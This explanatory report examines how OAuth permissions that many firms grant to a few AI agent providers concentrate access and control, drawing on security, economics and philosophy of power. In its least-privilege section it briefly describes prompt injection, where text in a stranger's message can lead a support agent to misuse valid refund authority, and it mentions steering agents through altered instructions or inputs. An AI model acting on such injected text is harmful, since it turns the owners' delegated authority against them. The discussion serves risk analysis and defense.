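# Authority accumulation: how permissions routed through a few AI providers can concentrate power

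## What it means to route many organizations' permissions through one provider

Authority accumulation is the build-up of many organizations' delegated authority in one provider or a few. The phrase is only a description, as the subject has no settled name. Authority here means the ability, granted by a system or its owner, to do something others can't, such as read a mailbox or release a payment. An organization delegates authority when it lets another person, company or program use it. Businesses now delegate some of their authority to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools. They usually reach these agents through a provider, a company whose service stands between an organization and its AI. Each customer grants the provider a small amount of authority and can revoke it, but the provider holds the authority granted by all its customers.

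Kortix's *How we run customer support with an AI agent* (2026) describes the permissions a small software company grants its agent, which can access the company's support inbox, its code and its account at Stripe, a payment processor. The agent sorts customers' messages, reproduces bugs in an isolated copy of the code and resolves what it can. Irreversible actions, those that move money or change a customer's account, wait for an employee. Kortix's example is a $640 refund for a damaged item, which exceeds the agent's $500 limit under company policy.

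Packages for ordinary offices add email and customer records. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced one in May 2026 in *Introducing Claude for Small Business*. It works inside a firm's Google or Microsoft email, HubSpot customer records, QuickBooks accounts and PayPal account. Anthropic's *Small Business* page lists 37 connectors, including Stripe and Salesforce. Every workflow starts in a mode that requires the owner's approval before it sends a message or moves money. Once the owner trusts a workflow, they can let it run on its own schedule.

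Kortix runs its agent on its own platform and keeps the credentials in its own encrypted store, without exposing them to the model. A firm that connects the same accounts through a hosted assistant relies on the assistant's provider to run the agent and store the credentials.

### The life of a permission grant

Most such connections use OAuth 2.0, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that people used to give outside programs their passwords, which gave each program access to everything the password protected. The owner could cut off one program only by changing the password, which cut off all of them, and anyone who broke into one of the programs got the password too. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a digital credential that lets a program perform a stated set of operations on an account for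 a limited time.

Suppose an employee connects a work Gmail account to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The employee signs in with Google and sees a consent screen listing the permissions ChatGPT requests. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* advises users to review them before approving. With Microsoft accounts, some permissions need an administrator's consent for the whole organization. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, Microsoft's confirmation screen has no separate checkbox for each permission, so the administrator must accept the complete request, which may cover several apps, or cancel it. To remove a required permission from the request beforehand, the administrator has to disable every ChatGPT action that depends on it.

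Organizations grant access by scope, a named bundle of operations. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reports that the Gmail scope on OpenAI's list, gmail.modify, covers reading, composing and sending mail, and excludes only immediate permanent deletion. A firm that wants only summaries of its inbox therefore also grants the ability to send mail in its name. An administrator can disable unwanted actions inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI treats its own action settings and the scopes approved at Google as separate checks, so the stored token would still allow sending.

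Anthropic asks for less access in some cases. Its *General questions* describes most of the company's own connectors for Google, Microsoft and Slack as read-only. For any connector, Claude requests the scopes that the connector lists as required. If it lists none, Anthropic warns, Claude requests those that the service's authorization server publishes, which may be broader than the connector needs.

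Once the employee approves, the authorization server issues the token, and the assistant presents it with each request. Anyone who holds a token of the common "bearer" type can use it, so where tokens are stored matters. Anthropic keeps the tokens for remote connectors in what it calls a token vault. It encrypts them, lets its programs fetch them to fulfil users' requests, and restricts and logs staff access. Desktop extensions run on the user's computer and store their credentials there.

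Some connectors don't require each user to sign in. An administrator can instead enter one fixed key, which Claude sends with every call from anyone in the organization. Anthropic is testing this feature with a limited set of organizations. A connector's developer can also supply a single credential for every organization that uses the connector.

Access tokens expire, so the authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the program exchanges for new access tokens without making the person sign in again. Claude's sign-in system requests a refresh token wherever the service advertises support for one, and renews access when the service rejects the old token or up to five minutes before it expires. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains how developers can turn on the same kind of renewal for servers that use MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard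 for linking models to tools). Without it, ChatGPT may lose access when the first authorization expires. Automatic renewal is sensible product design, but it also means that a permission granted in a hurry can last until someone remembers to revoke it.

An employee can revoke the grant with one click, but doing so may have less effect than they expect. On disconnection, Anthropic deletes the tokens from its systems, and it tells users that Claude loses access immediately. Services vary in how they handle revocation. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires services to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If a service doesn't support revoking access tokens, any it has already issued keep working until they expire. Even when a service does revoke a token, the change can take time to reach every server.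 *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that would revoke all of a user's tokens at a service, but it is an internet draft and not yet a standard.

Disconnecting a Google account from ChatGPT also leaves existing chats and saved memories in place, and the user has to delete those separately, according to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*. Similarly, when an administrator changes the policy on future ChatGPT actions, the consent at Google or Microsoft doesn't change. Revoking access doesn't recall emails the agent has sent, reverse payments it has made or retrieve files it has passed to a third party.

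### The layers at which access collects

Several companies stand between the employee and the mailbox, and they hold different things. In the table below, an inference provider runs AI models on its own machines for its customers. An identity service verifies who an employee is and confirms this to other services.

| Layer | What it can see | What it can do | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | The machines, storage and traffic it hosts, except what customers encrypt against it | Copy or alter what runs on its machines | A hosting account, and every service that depends on it |
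| Model developer | Little, if another company runs the model; otherwise the same as an inference provider | Shape the model's behavior through training and updates | Access to models it hosts, though not copies that customers have already downloaded |
| Inference provider | The text the model receives, including documents and results from tools | Change the model or its output, and so the agent's next action | The model's responses |
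| Agent platform | Tool calls, their results and often the tokens | Act on connected accounts | One connection, one customer or all customers |
| Identity service | Who signs in to which service, and when | Vouch for a user, and so open that user's accounts | Sign-ins across an organization |

The entries for the first three layers follow from where the data has to travel, because a model cannot summarize a document that its operator's machines never receive. These entries describe what is technically possible, and contracts usually allow much less. One company can also occupy several layers. Google and Microsoft each sell cloud computing, AI models, agents, identity services and mailboxes.

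Tokens collect mainly at the agent platform, though how many depends on the product. Developers who call Anthropic's models directly obtain and renew tokens themselves and pass one along with the call, according to *Messages API MCP connector*, a summary of the documentation by the software vendor Zuplo. Zuplo's *Claude Managed Agents* reports that Anthropic can hold and use the refresh token to renew access for agents it hosts. Stripe's *Decagon AI decreases costs for customer support operations by 65%* describes a case where a single key is enough for agents from Decagon, a customer-support platform, to connect to a client's Stripe account, where they can look up individual customers' billing details.

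A platform's customers can appear to a connected service as a single program. Anthropic tells developers that enterprise customers of Claude normally connect through the same OAuth application as everyone else, and that each user's own permissions limit what that user can reach. A service that blocked this application would therefore cut off everyone who connects through it. The application is a chokepoint, a position in a network from which one party can cut others off.

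Identity services centralize the grants on the customer's side. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* introduced a way for administrators to authorize a connector once for everyone in their organization, through the identity service Okta. Previously, each employee authorized each connector individually. An engineer at one customer reported that 2,000 employees were connected with "zero extra steps".

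Managing access centrally improves security. When an administrator removes a departing employee from Okta, the employee loses connector access too. Sessions already open last until the token expires or someone revokes it, according to Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization*, but administrators can use short-lived tokens because renewing them takes nobody any effort. Central management also removes 2,000 separate occasions on which a person looked at a consent screen, however useful those were.

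### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described the underlying problem and set out eight design principles. Least privilege, now the best known, is the principle that a program or user should hold only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse.

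Another of their principles, least common mechanism, bears more directly on accumulation. Designers should minimize the machinery that many users share and depend on, since it has to satisfy every one of them and a mistake in it can harm them all. A token vault that serves thousands of companies is such machinery. Vaults may still be justified, because a ten-person firm would probably guard its own tokens worse than a large provider does. But if firms kept their own tokens, a thief would have to break into each firm separately.

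The second classic idea comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare gave its compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Customers who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records. Nothing had malfunctioned, but the compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare and no way to indicate which it was using for each file. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks in this way into using its access on their behalf.

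An AI agent is in much the same position but has wider access. A support agent like the one at Kortix reads messages from strangers and has access to code and payments. A message may contain text that the model treats as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent has the right to issue refunds even though the stranger does not. Bucci, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the industry's Decentralized Identity Foundation, calls this "Confused deputy 2.0" and writes, "The authority is valid. The action is not." OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards reduce the risk of prompt injection but do not eliminate it.

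Least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task requires, would limit the harm if anyone knew in advance which permissions an agent would need. They are fairly easy to identify for conventional software, because the code spells out how to do the job. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues argue in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, another draft for the same foundation, that an agent's needs change because it works out the steps as it goes. They imagine an agent whose owner wants it to pay bills the day before they are due. It needs authority to move money, which would also let it put the money into a risky venture.

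The owner could make the agent ask for permission every time, but people tire of that, click OK without much thought and eventually grant broad access to stop the interruptions. The draft calls this pattern authority creep and suggests having the agent ask only before risky actions, which is roughly what Kortix does with large refunds.

Bucci points out that grants with no end date pile up and outlive the reasons for them, and that the holder of several grants can combine them to do things that no single grant was meant to allow. For example, many services send password-reset links by email, so access to a mailbox can open accounts that nobody connected. Agents also pass work to other agents. An article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a finance assistant that asks a summarizing agent to go through customer transactions, so the second agent works on records that no policy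 authorized it to use. Narrower forms of delegation exist, but common tools seldom enforce them. These arguments are based on how the systems work, and the two foundation drafts offer little measurement of how often such problems occur.

### From many grants to practical control

Authority accumulates when many firms give their tokens to the same provider, which is a different problem from one firm issuing an overbroad token. If 5,000 companies each connect twenty mailboxes to one agent platform, that platform holds tokens for 100,000 mailboxes, although no customer granted it access to more than twenty.

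Market share is a poor guide to how much authority a provider holds. A chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users who only type questions, which gives its maker almost no authority over their accounts. A niche product can hold a great deal. In 2025, thieves stole tokens from Drift, a sales-chat tool, and used them to enter hundreds of its customers' systems. Owning computing power is also a different kind of advantage, because an agent platform can rent every chip it uses and still hold its customers' tokens.

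Access can build up with one provider without anyone intending to concentrate power. Customers grant it because it saves them work, and providers keep it because the product would not run without it. Someone who wanted to seize power might still find the accumulated access useful.

A provider's formal authority is what its contracts and its customers' settings entitle it to do. Practical control is what a party can make happen or prevent, regardless of its contract. For example, Anthropic commits to using stored credentials only to fulfil users' requests. That commitment binds the company, but an intruder who got into the credential vault could do anything the credentials allow.

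A firm keeps its right to disconnect from an agent at any time, but if its support, invoicing and payroll have run through that agent for two years and no one remembers the old procedures, disconnecting could halt the business. An inference provider may hold no access tokens and still have practical control, because its model's output determines what the agent does next.

People other than the customer can use accumulated access in three ways. An outsider can steal it by taking tokens from the provider and using them to enter customers' accounts. The provider can withhold it, by its own decision or on a government's orders, and so stop work that depends on the agents. Someone can also steer what the agents do with it by changing the model, its instructions or the material it reads. These uses only partly match Saltzer and Schroeder's three categories of security violation, which are unauthorized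 release of information, unauthorized modification and denial of use. Theft can lead to all three violations. Withholding is a denial of use, but it may be lawful. Steering works through valid tokens and permitted actions, so a customer's logs may show nothing unusual. Partly for that reason, the evidence is uneven. Breach reports and dated notices document thefts and withdrawals of access, while most of what researchers know about steering comes from experiments and scenarios.

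## Theoretical models: when separate grants of access add up to power

When many firms move their access to one provider, the average number of breaches can fall while the worst possible year gets much worse, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows.

### A thousand firms and one provider

Suppose 1,000 firms each guard their own accounts, and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach each year. On average, thieves break into 20 firms a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually falls from that average, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4.4. Nearly every year has between 10 and 30 breaches, and the chance of more than 100 in a year is below one in a trillion trillion.

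Now suppose all 1,000 firms hand their access to one provider, which has a 1% yearly chance of a breach that exposes every customer. The average falls to 10 exposed firms a year, but each year there is a 99% chance that no firms are exposed and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are exposed together. The standard deviation is about 99.5 firms.

Dividing the firms among four independent providers, each with 250 customers and the same 1% annual risk, keeps the average at 10 exposed firms per year and halves the standard deviation to about 50. At least one provider is breached in about 3.9% of years, compared with 1% for a single provider, but each breach exposes a quarter of the firms instead of all of them. All four providers are breached in the same year about once in 100 million years.

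That protection mostly disappears if the four providers share a major source of risk. Suppose half of each provider's risk comes from a cloud company or a code library that all four use. Each firm's risk stays at about 1%, but the chance that all 1,000 fall in one year rises from one in 100 million to one in 200. This is a correlated failure, in which many organizations fail at once from a shared cause. If all of the risk came from the shared component, four providers would be no safer than one. A customer can't tell from the brand names how much of their risk the providers share.

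| Arrangement | Average firms breached per year | Standard deviation | Chance of any breach in a year | Chance that all 1,000 fall in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 firms on their own | 20 | 4.4 | Near certain | Practically zero |
| One provider | 10 | 99.5 | 1% | 1% |
| Four independent providers | 10 | 50 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| Four providers that share half their risk | 10 | 79 | 2.5% | 1 in 200 |

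The contrast between the first two rows rests on two assumptions. The first is that separate firms fail independently, but many run the same email software, so their failures are not fully independent. The second is that a breach of the provider exposes every customer, but a provider can isolate its customers from each other. If thieves who broke into large providers usually reached only a few customers, the example would overstate the danger.

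### Are large providers safer?

Providers can afford specialists that a ten-person firm can't, and they see attacks on many customers at once. Geer, Jardine and Leverett acknowledge this in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (2020), though most of the paper is about the dangers of concentration. Antivirus companies with more users spot new malware sooner, and Gmail's spam filter learns from the messages its many users mark as spam. One study they cite found that commercial antivirus software stopped 62% of malware on first exposure.

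The invented provider is also safer, since it halves the average number of breaches. If a breach harms each firm equally however many others are hit, the firms should move to it. But total harm may grow faster than the number of victims. There may not be enough specialists to help 1,000 firms recover in the same week, and a thief who holds 1,000 companies' payment accounts can attempt things that a thief with 20 can't. With these numbers, the single provider is the worse choice if doubling the number of firms hit multiplies the total harm by more than about 2.3. If doubling the number quadruples the harm, the provider's yearly breach risk would have to be about 0.04%, nearly 50 times lower than that of a firm on its own, for the average harm to be the same under both arrangements.

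The example assumes that the provider's risk replaces the firm's own, which is fair when a firm shuts down its mail server and moves its mail to Google. An agent platform more often receives a token for an account that the firm keeps, so a thief can get in through either the firm or the platform. Each firm's risk is then 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or 2.98%, and the average number of firms breached rises to about 30 a year. However good the platform's security is, it reduces the total risk only if it also protects against access through the firm, for instance by detecting intruders in the mailbox.

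### The attacker's side

A provider's risk also depends on how many people try to break in, which is likely to rise with its number of customers. Suppose access to one firm is worth $5,000 to a thief and breaking in costs $10,000. The thief would lose money by attacking that firm. But access to a provider with 1,000 such customers is worth $5 million, so an attack is profitable even if getting past the provider's defenses costs $1 million. Each new customer makes a break-in more valuable, while its cost may stay the same, so the 1% in the example can't be a fixed number.

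Geer and colleagues describe this pattern in older software. For years malware authors wrote for Windows and ignored the Mac, whose users thought it was immune. The paper also summarizes a formal model by O'Donnell (2008) that explains this neglect by market share alone. In the model, if both systems are equally easy to break, a rational malware author ignores the Mac until it has about a sixth of the market.

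They then calculate when a small firm should stop relying on a big one. Suppose the small firm stops 75% of the attacks it faces and the provider stops 99.9%. If each faces one attack, the small firm is much better off with the provider. But the provider's chance of stopping every attack falls as attacks accumulate, reaching 75% after 287. So a small firm that would have faced one attack on its own is safer with the provider only if the provider faces 287 or fewer. If the small firm would have faced two attacks, the limit rises to 575. If attackers would never have noticed the small firm, moving to the provider is a mistake no matter how few attacks the provider faces.

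The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The paper mentions that the US Department of Defense receives 36 million potentially malicious emails a day. At that rate, a defender that stopped 99.9% of attempts would almost surely fail within about eleven seconds. But real attempts vary enormously, most are hopeless, and defenders learn from the ones they stop. Geer and colleagues also point out that layers of defense make the arithmetic favor the defender, since three independent barriers that each stop 90% of intruders together stop 99.9%.

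They add data on patching, the repair of known flaws. In a sample of 300 enterprises, the median large one took 157 days longer than the median small one to fix three-quarters of the flaws that nobody was yet exploiting. The large companies were of every kind, so the figure shows that size alone doesn't make a company quick to patch, but it is weak evidence about a cloud provider whose business depends on security. Better evidence would be the breach rate per customer at providers as they grow. If that rate stayed flat or fell while the number of customers multiplied, the attacker's side of the argument would be much weaker.

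### The monoculture argument

People worried about shared weaknesses before AI agents existed. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and other security specialists argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Most of the world's computers ran its operating systems, so most were vulnerable to the same viruses and worms at the same time. The specialists called this a monoculture, a farming term for growing a single crop, and argued that diversity was the only solution.

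Bradner (2004) called such warnings "accurate but irrelevant". If an organization bought from ten vendors that shared no code, a single flaw would endanger only about 10% of its machines. But ten such vendors didn't exist, and he thought it nearly impossible to name more than three. The same is probably true of the most capable AI models today, though less so of the agent platforms built on them.

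Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, found three flaws in his earlier argument. First, computers with the same software still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings. The Storm worm reached between one and ten million machines, at most 1% of the more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity requires money and expertise, and experts who lock down one system may do better than less skilled staff who run two. Third, two systems are little better than one, and a network that mixes them is open to attacks on either.

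Some of these replies apply to delegated access better than others. A worm has to defeat each computer separately, which is why local differences saved most of them. A thief who steals tokens from a provider has valid credentials, so a customer's firewall has no basis for blocking them. The customer's protection then depends on the scope of the token and how soon it expires. The point about mixed networks applies to a firm that connects its mailbox to two agent platforms, since either could leak it. It doesn't apply to a thousand firms that each use one platform, and if they choose different ones, that can limit the damage across the economy.

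A workshop for the US Air Force, which wanted nearly identical software on all its desktop computers, reached a more exact answer. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, sorted attacks by the kind of mistake they exploit:

- Configuration attacks exploit the way someone set a system up. Uniformity helps here, because experts can prepare one careful configuration for everybody.
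- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, because one error is present on every machine.
- Trust attacks exploit a system's assumption that another system is safe. Diversity can make these worse, because one weak machine may open the rest of the network.

An agent platform fits this scheme well. Its engineers can set cautious default permissions for thousands of customers who would otherwise guess, but an error in its token vault affects all of them, and the services it connects to trust its requests. The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead and to add artificial diversity, which means randomly changing each copy of a program, for example by shuffling its memory layout, so that an attack built for one copy fails on another. This defense works only some of the time, and it often turns a takeover into a crash. For a token vault, the nearest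 equivalent would be a separate encryption key for each customer, stored outside the vault.

The workshop had no public data on which kind of attack was most common, though it believed that configuration errors were. Whether a shared provider is an improvement depends on what causes most losses. If the main cause is customers' own misconfigured permissions, a shared provider is better, and the monoculture argument still applies, but to rarer and larger events.

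### What a central position allows

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), political scientists Farrell and Newman examine how states can gain power from networks that work as intended. They observe that networks for money and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because everyone gains by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect).

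Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European Union sanctions. Nobody built SWIFT for either purpose. Banks joined one by one because it was convenient, much as firms now connect their accounts to an AI assistant.

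Besides a central position, the state needs jurisdiction over the hub and institutions that can use it, such as an agency with the legal power to demand records or order a disconnection, and staff who know what to look for. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT with the internet because American jurisdiction and institutions differed between the two. By their reasoning, a government that hosts the leading AI providers has an option other governments lack, but whether it can use that option depends on its laws. The US government used one such law in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

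An agent platform that holds its customers' access tokens goes beyond this theory because it can act in their names. Whoever commands the platform can impersonate customers as well as watch them and cut them off. SWIFT, by contrast, can read a bank's payment message or refuse to carry it, but it can't decide to send a payment from the bank's account.

The theory assumes that users of the hub can't easily go elsewhere. Using a chokepoint weakens it, since the targets start looking for other routes. If a large provider cut off a group of customers and they easily moved to a competitor within a day, without conceding anything, that would be good evidence that the provider's central position gave it little power over them.

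### Control over what the contract leaves open

Customers' contracts with their providers can't settle all this in advance. In their work on incomplete contracts, Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and Moore (1990) started from the fact that nobody can list every future event in an agreement. Whoever decides what happens in cases the contract doesn't cover has residual control. An agreement with an agent platform may fix the price and the promised uptime, yet leave open when the provider may retire a model, which actions need a person's approval, or how much notice the provider gives before changing either.

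Residual control matters most after a customer has spent money on something worth much more with one supplier than with any other. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a firm can spend $100,000 to build its invoicing around one provider's agent. The result will be worth $160,000 with that provider and $20,000 with any other. Once the firm has spent the money, continuing with the provider is worth $140,000 more than leaving. If the provider uses its freedom over price and terms to take half of that, the firm ends up with $20,000 plus $70,000, or $90,000. It has lost $10,000 on a project that created a net $60,000 of value. A firm that foresees this loss won't start the project, a problem economists call hold-up.

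With the same figures, if the firm could move its work to a competitor and keep $60,000 of the value, it would come out with $110,000 and the project would go ahead. The firm would not have to switch to get this result, because the provider would know that it could.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, connect this theory to Aghion and Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal and real authority, which resembles the difference between a contractual right and practical control. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, makes the related claim that when offices adopt agents, leverage moves to whoever sets an agent's objectives and permission limits, even though the organization chart stays the same. Shariff, an independent researcher, proposes a score for the gap between an organization's documented authority and how people actually exercise it, but hasn't yet tried it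 on a real organization.

Hold-up is easier to test than most of these ideas. It predicts that providers will offer worse terms to customers who have built their work around them than to new customers who could still choose another provider. If both groups were offered the same terms, reputation or competition would be protecting existing customers in ways the contract can't.

### The Delegation Rights model

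Zhang and Xu have built the most detailed model of residual control over AI agents. It has three parties: a user, the company that supplies the user's agent, and a platform where the user has an account, such as an online shop or a messaging app. The model is about who decides whether an agent may do things in the account that the user is already allowed to do by hand.

The paper calls the user's claim a delegation right and defines it narrowly. The user can revoke it at any time. The agent acts in the user's name and can do only what the user could do. The right covers only the way the user operates the account, so it gives nobody permission to copy the platform's data or get around its security.

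They compare three ways of assigning control:

- Under Platform Control, the platform may block any agent it likes.
- Under User Control, the user has a protected right to employ an agent.
- Under Certified Delegation, the right protects only agents that meet a published risk standard, and the platform may still refuse the others.

The game starts with one of these rules in force. Each party makes an investment it can't recover. The user designs workflows, the agent company adapts its software to the platform and builds in safeguards, and the platform spends on infrastructure and fraud prevention. The parties then bargain over the gains.

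In the baseline, the gains equal 10 × u^0.20 × a^0.30 × p^0.25, where u, a and p are the investments of the user, the agent company and the platform. Because the terms multiply, each party's investment makes the others' more valuable. Agents also impose costs on the platform and on outsiders, for example through fraud or leaked messages. These costs equal 0.15 ÷ (1 + 2a), so they shrink as the agent company invests more.

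For the bargaining, Zhang and Xu use the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds when the parties join in every possible order. The agent company's share comes to

(2 × N + UA + AP − 2 × UP) ÷ 6

Here N is the net gain when all three cooperate, and each pair of letters stands for what two parties can achieve without the third. The key term is UA, the value that the user and the agent company can produce against the platform's wishes. UA is zero under Platform Control, because the platform shuts the agent out. Under User Control it is positive and grows as the user and the agent company invest, so both have a reason to invest more.

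The formula also implies that under User Control, the agent company does too little to make its agent safer. The costs that agents impose on others are part of N, and the company's share includes only a third of N, so the company pays the full expense of making its agent safer but gets only a third of the benefit. Certified Delegation is meant to fix this by making the protected right conditional on safety.

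The baseline run gives these results. In the ideal case, someone chooses all three investments for the common good.

| Rule | Agent company's investment | Total welfare | Shortfall from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.89 | 10.90 | none |
| Platform Control | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User Control | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified Delegation | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

Taking the veto away from the platform accounts for only two percentage points of the improvement. Most of it comes from the standard, which leads the agent company to invest almost twice as much. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that the best standard requires more than the company would choose to do just to gain access, so a regulator might have to add subsidies or bonds. If the standard is too strict, agent companies don't certify and the platform regains its veto.

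The published numbers don't follow exactly from the published formulas. With the investments given for Certified Delegation, the formula for gains yields about 13.1, but the paper prints 11.52. Recalculating welfare from the formulas gives roughly 8.6, 8.8 and 9.6 for the three rules, so their ranking doesn't change. The paper also reports 14 variations of the model. Platform Control reduced the agent company's investment in all 14, and Certified Delegation performed best in 13. However, the paper still contains a drafting note that the list of variations may need to be "updated to match the code before submission", so there is some doubt about which ones were run.

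The choice between the two simpler rules depends on the setting. Zhang and Xu model a shopping site and a closed messaging service, with two disputes in mind: Amazon's with the AI company Perplexity, and WeChat's with the assistant Doubao. User Control clearly beats Platform Control on the shopping site, but only just does so in the messaging service, where an agent reads messages from people who never agreed to it. Certification does better than both rules in each setting, and nearly all of its benefit comes from extra investment rather than reduced risk. Zhang and Xu chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism and didn't estimate them from data. The central prediction can still be tested, because the hold-up explanation would be wrong if agent companies adapted their products just as eagerly to platforms that can expel them as to platforms that can't.

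The model's main limitation for studying authority accumulation is that it has only one user and one agent company, so it can't represent the added risk when an agent company has 100,000 customers instead of one. It also treats the user and the agent company as natural allies against the platform, although a user can become dependent on the agent company too.

The share formula can be taken a little further than the paper takes it. UP is what the user and the platform could produce without the agent, by working by hand as they did before. It starts at 60% of what their investments would support. As staff forget the old procedures, UP falls, and each dollar it loses adds 33 cents to the agent company's share and takes about 17 cents each from the user and the platform. The agent company therefore gains bargaining power without a change to its contract or technology.

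Certification could also add to the concentration, because platforms would lose the right to turn away certified agents and those agents would reach more accounts. Zhang and Xu show that only companies with low enough compliance costs would certify, and they warn that a needlessly expensive standard could keep competitors out. A certification policy would have to address the risk that users, freed from one gatekeeper, are left with a few large agent companies.

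### Power that needs justification even when used well

All these models measure power by the harm it could do or the money it could extract. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that these measures are incomplete. His *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. He argues that the more people rely on a piece of software, the more it centralizes power in those who control it.

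His example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In the past, an individual could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislation or the courts. The chief executive of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, can now influence them by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. The executive gained this influence because many courts each bought the program, though none of them voted to grant it.

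*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) measures power by its degree (how much it affects a person), its scope (how much of their life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people it covers). A small effect on each person can add up to a lot of power over all of them. Someone who could make every voter a fraction of a percent more likely to choose a particular candidate might decide a close election, despite having little power over any one voter. Default settings on an agent platform work similarly. If the platform raises the amount an agent may refund without approval from $100 to $500, hardly any customer will notice, but the rule will have changed in thousands of businesses at once.

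Lazar argues that such power needs a justification even when it does good. Being subject to someone else's control conflicts with individual freedom and with people's standing as equals, and a society that depends on the choices of a few executives isn't governing itself. Good results may outweigh these objections, but answering them requires that the right people hold the power and exercise it by proper procedures, which include giving reasons, hearing complaints and being open to removal.

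Lazar illustrates the point with COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. To work well on phones, the apps needed a Bluetooth system that Apple and Google had designed. The companies chose a version that protected privacy but that health authorities couldn't combine with their own tracing. Lazar leaves open whether this was the right balance, but he objects that two companies chose it for everyone when the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

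A provider can fairly say that it doesn't govern businesses that signed a contract and can easily leave. This argument is weaker once a business depends on its agents, and it doesn't cover people who never signed a contract. When an agent handles a refund or screens a job application, the provider's defaults affect a customer or applicant who has no contract to cancel.

Observation can test the factual premise of this argument, but not its moral part. Lazar assumes that a choice made at the center carries through to the decisions made with the software. But judges can disregard a COMPAS score, and administrators can change an agent's default limits. If most of them did so, and in different directions, control of the software would give its maker much less power than Lazar supposes.

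## Market data, surveys and outages: how dependent organizations are

A provider gains more power from its central position when more organizations rely on it and when they would find it harder to manage without it. Market researchers estimate how customers divide their spending, and regulators and vendors survey firms about their suppliers. Outages are messier evidence but often more informative, because they show what stops working when a supplier is unavailable for a few hours.

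### Cloud spending and the concentration index

Synergy Research Group estimates that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). Amazon Web Services (AWS) took 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each, and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, had 3%. Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time, with 2%.

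Synergy sells market research, and its figures are estimates that differ from other firms'. For the third quarter of 2025, Synergy estimated Google's share at 13%, while another estimate, in Advanced Television's *Research*, put it at 11%. The two-point difference doesn't change the ranking, but it is as large as Anthropic's entire share.

Economists often summarize market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case about 3.3. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 *Merger Guidelines* classify a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

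The squares of Synergy's latest market shares add up to about 1,350, the same as in a market of 7.4 equal firms. Concentration fell slightly during the year. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three largest companies at 63% of spending in the third quarter of 2025, and they now have 61%. But the market grew so fast that customers still moved more work to those three, and quarterly spending with them rose from about $67 billion to $102 billion.

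A worldwide figure can also hide concentration because it counts suppliers, such as China Telecom, that few British firms would consider. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which can compel companies to hand over data, looked only at British customers. In the final decision of its cloud services market investigation (2025), it found that AWS and Microsoft each took 30% to 40% of spending on infrastructure services, with Google a distant third. The squares of the two leaders' shares alone add up to between 1,800 and 3,200, so the British market passes the American threshold, while the worldwide market falls well short of it.

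### Models and agent platforms

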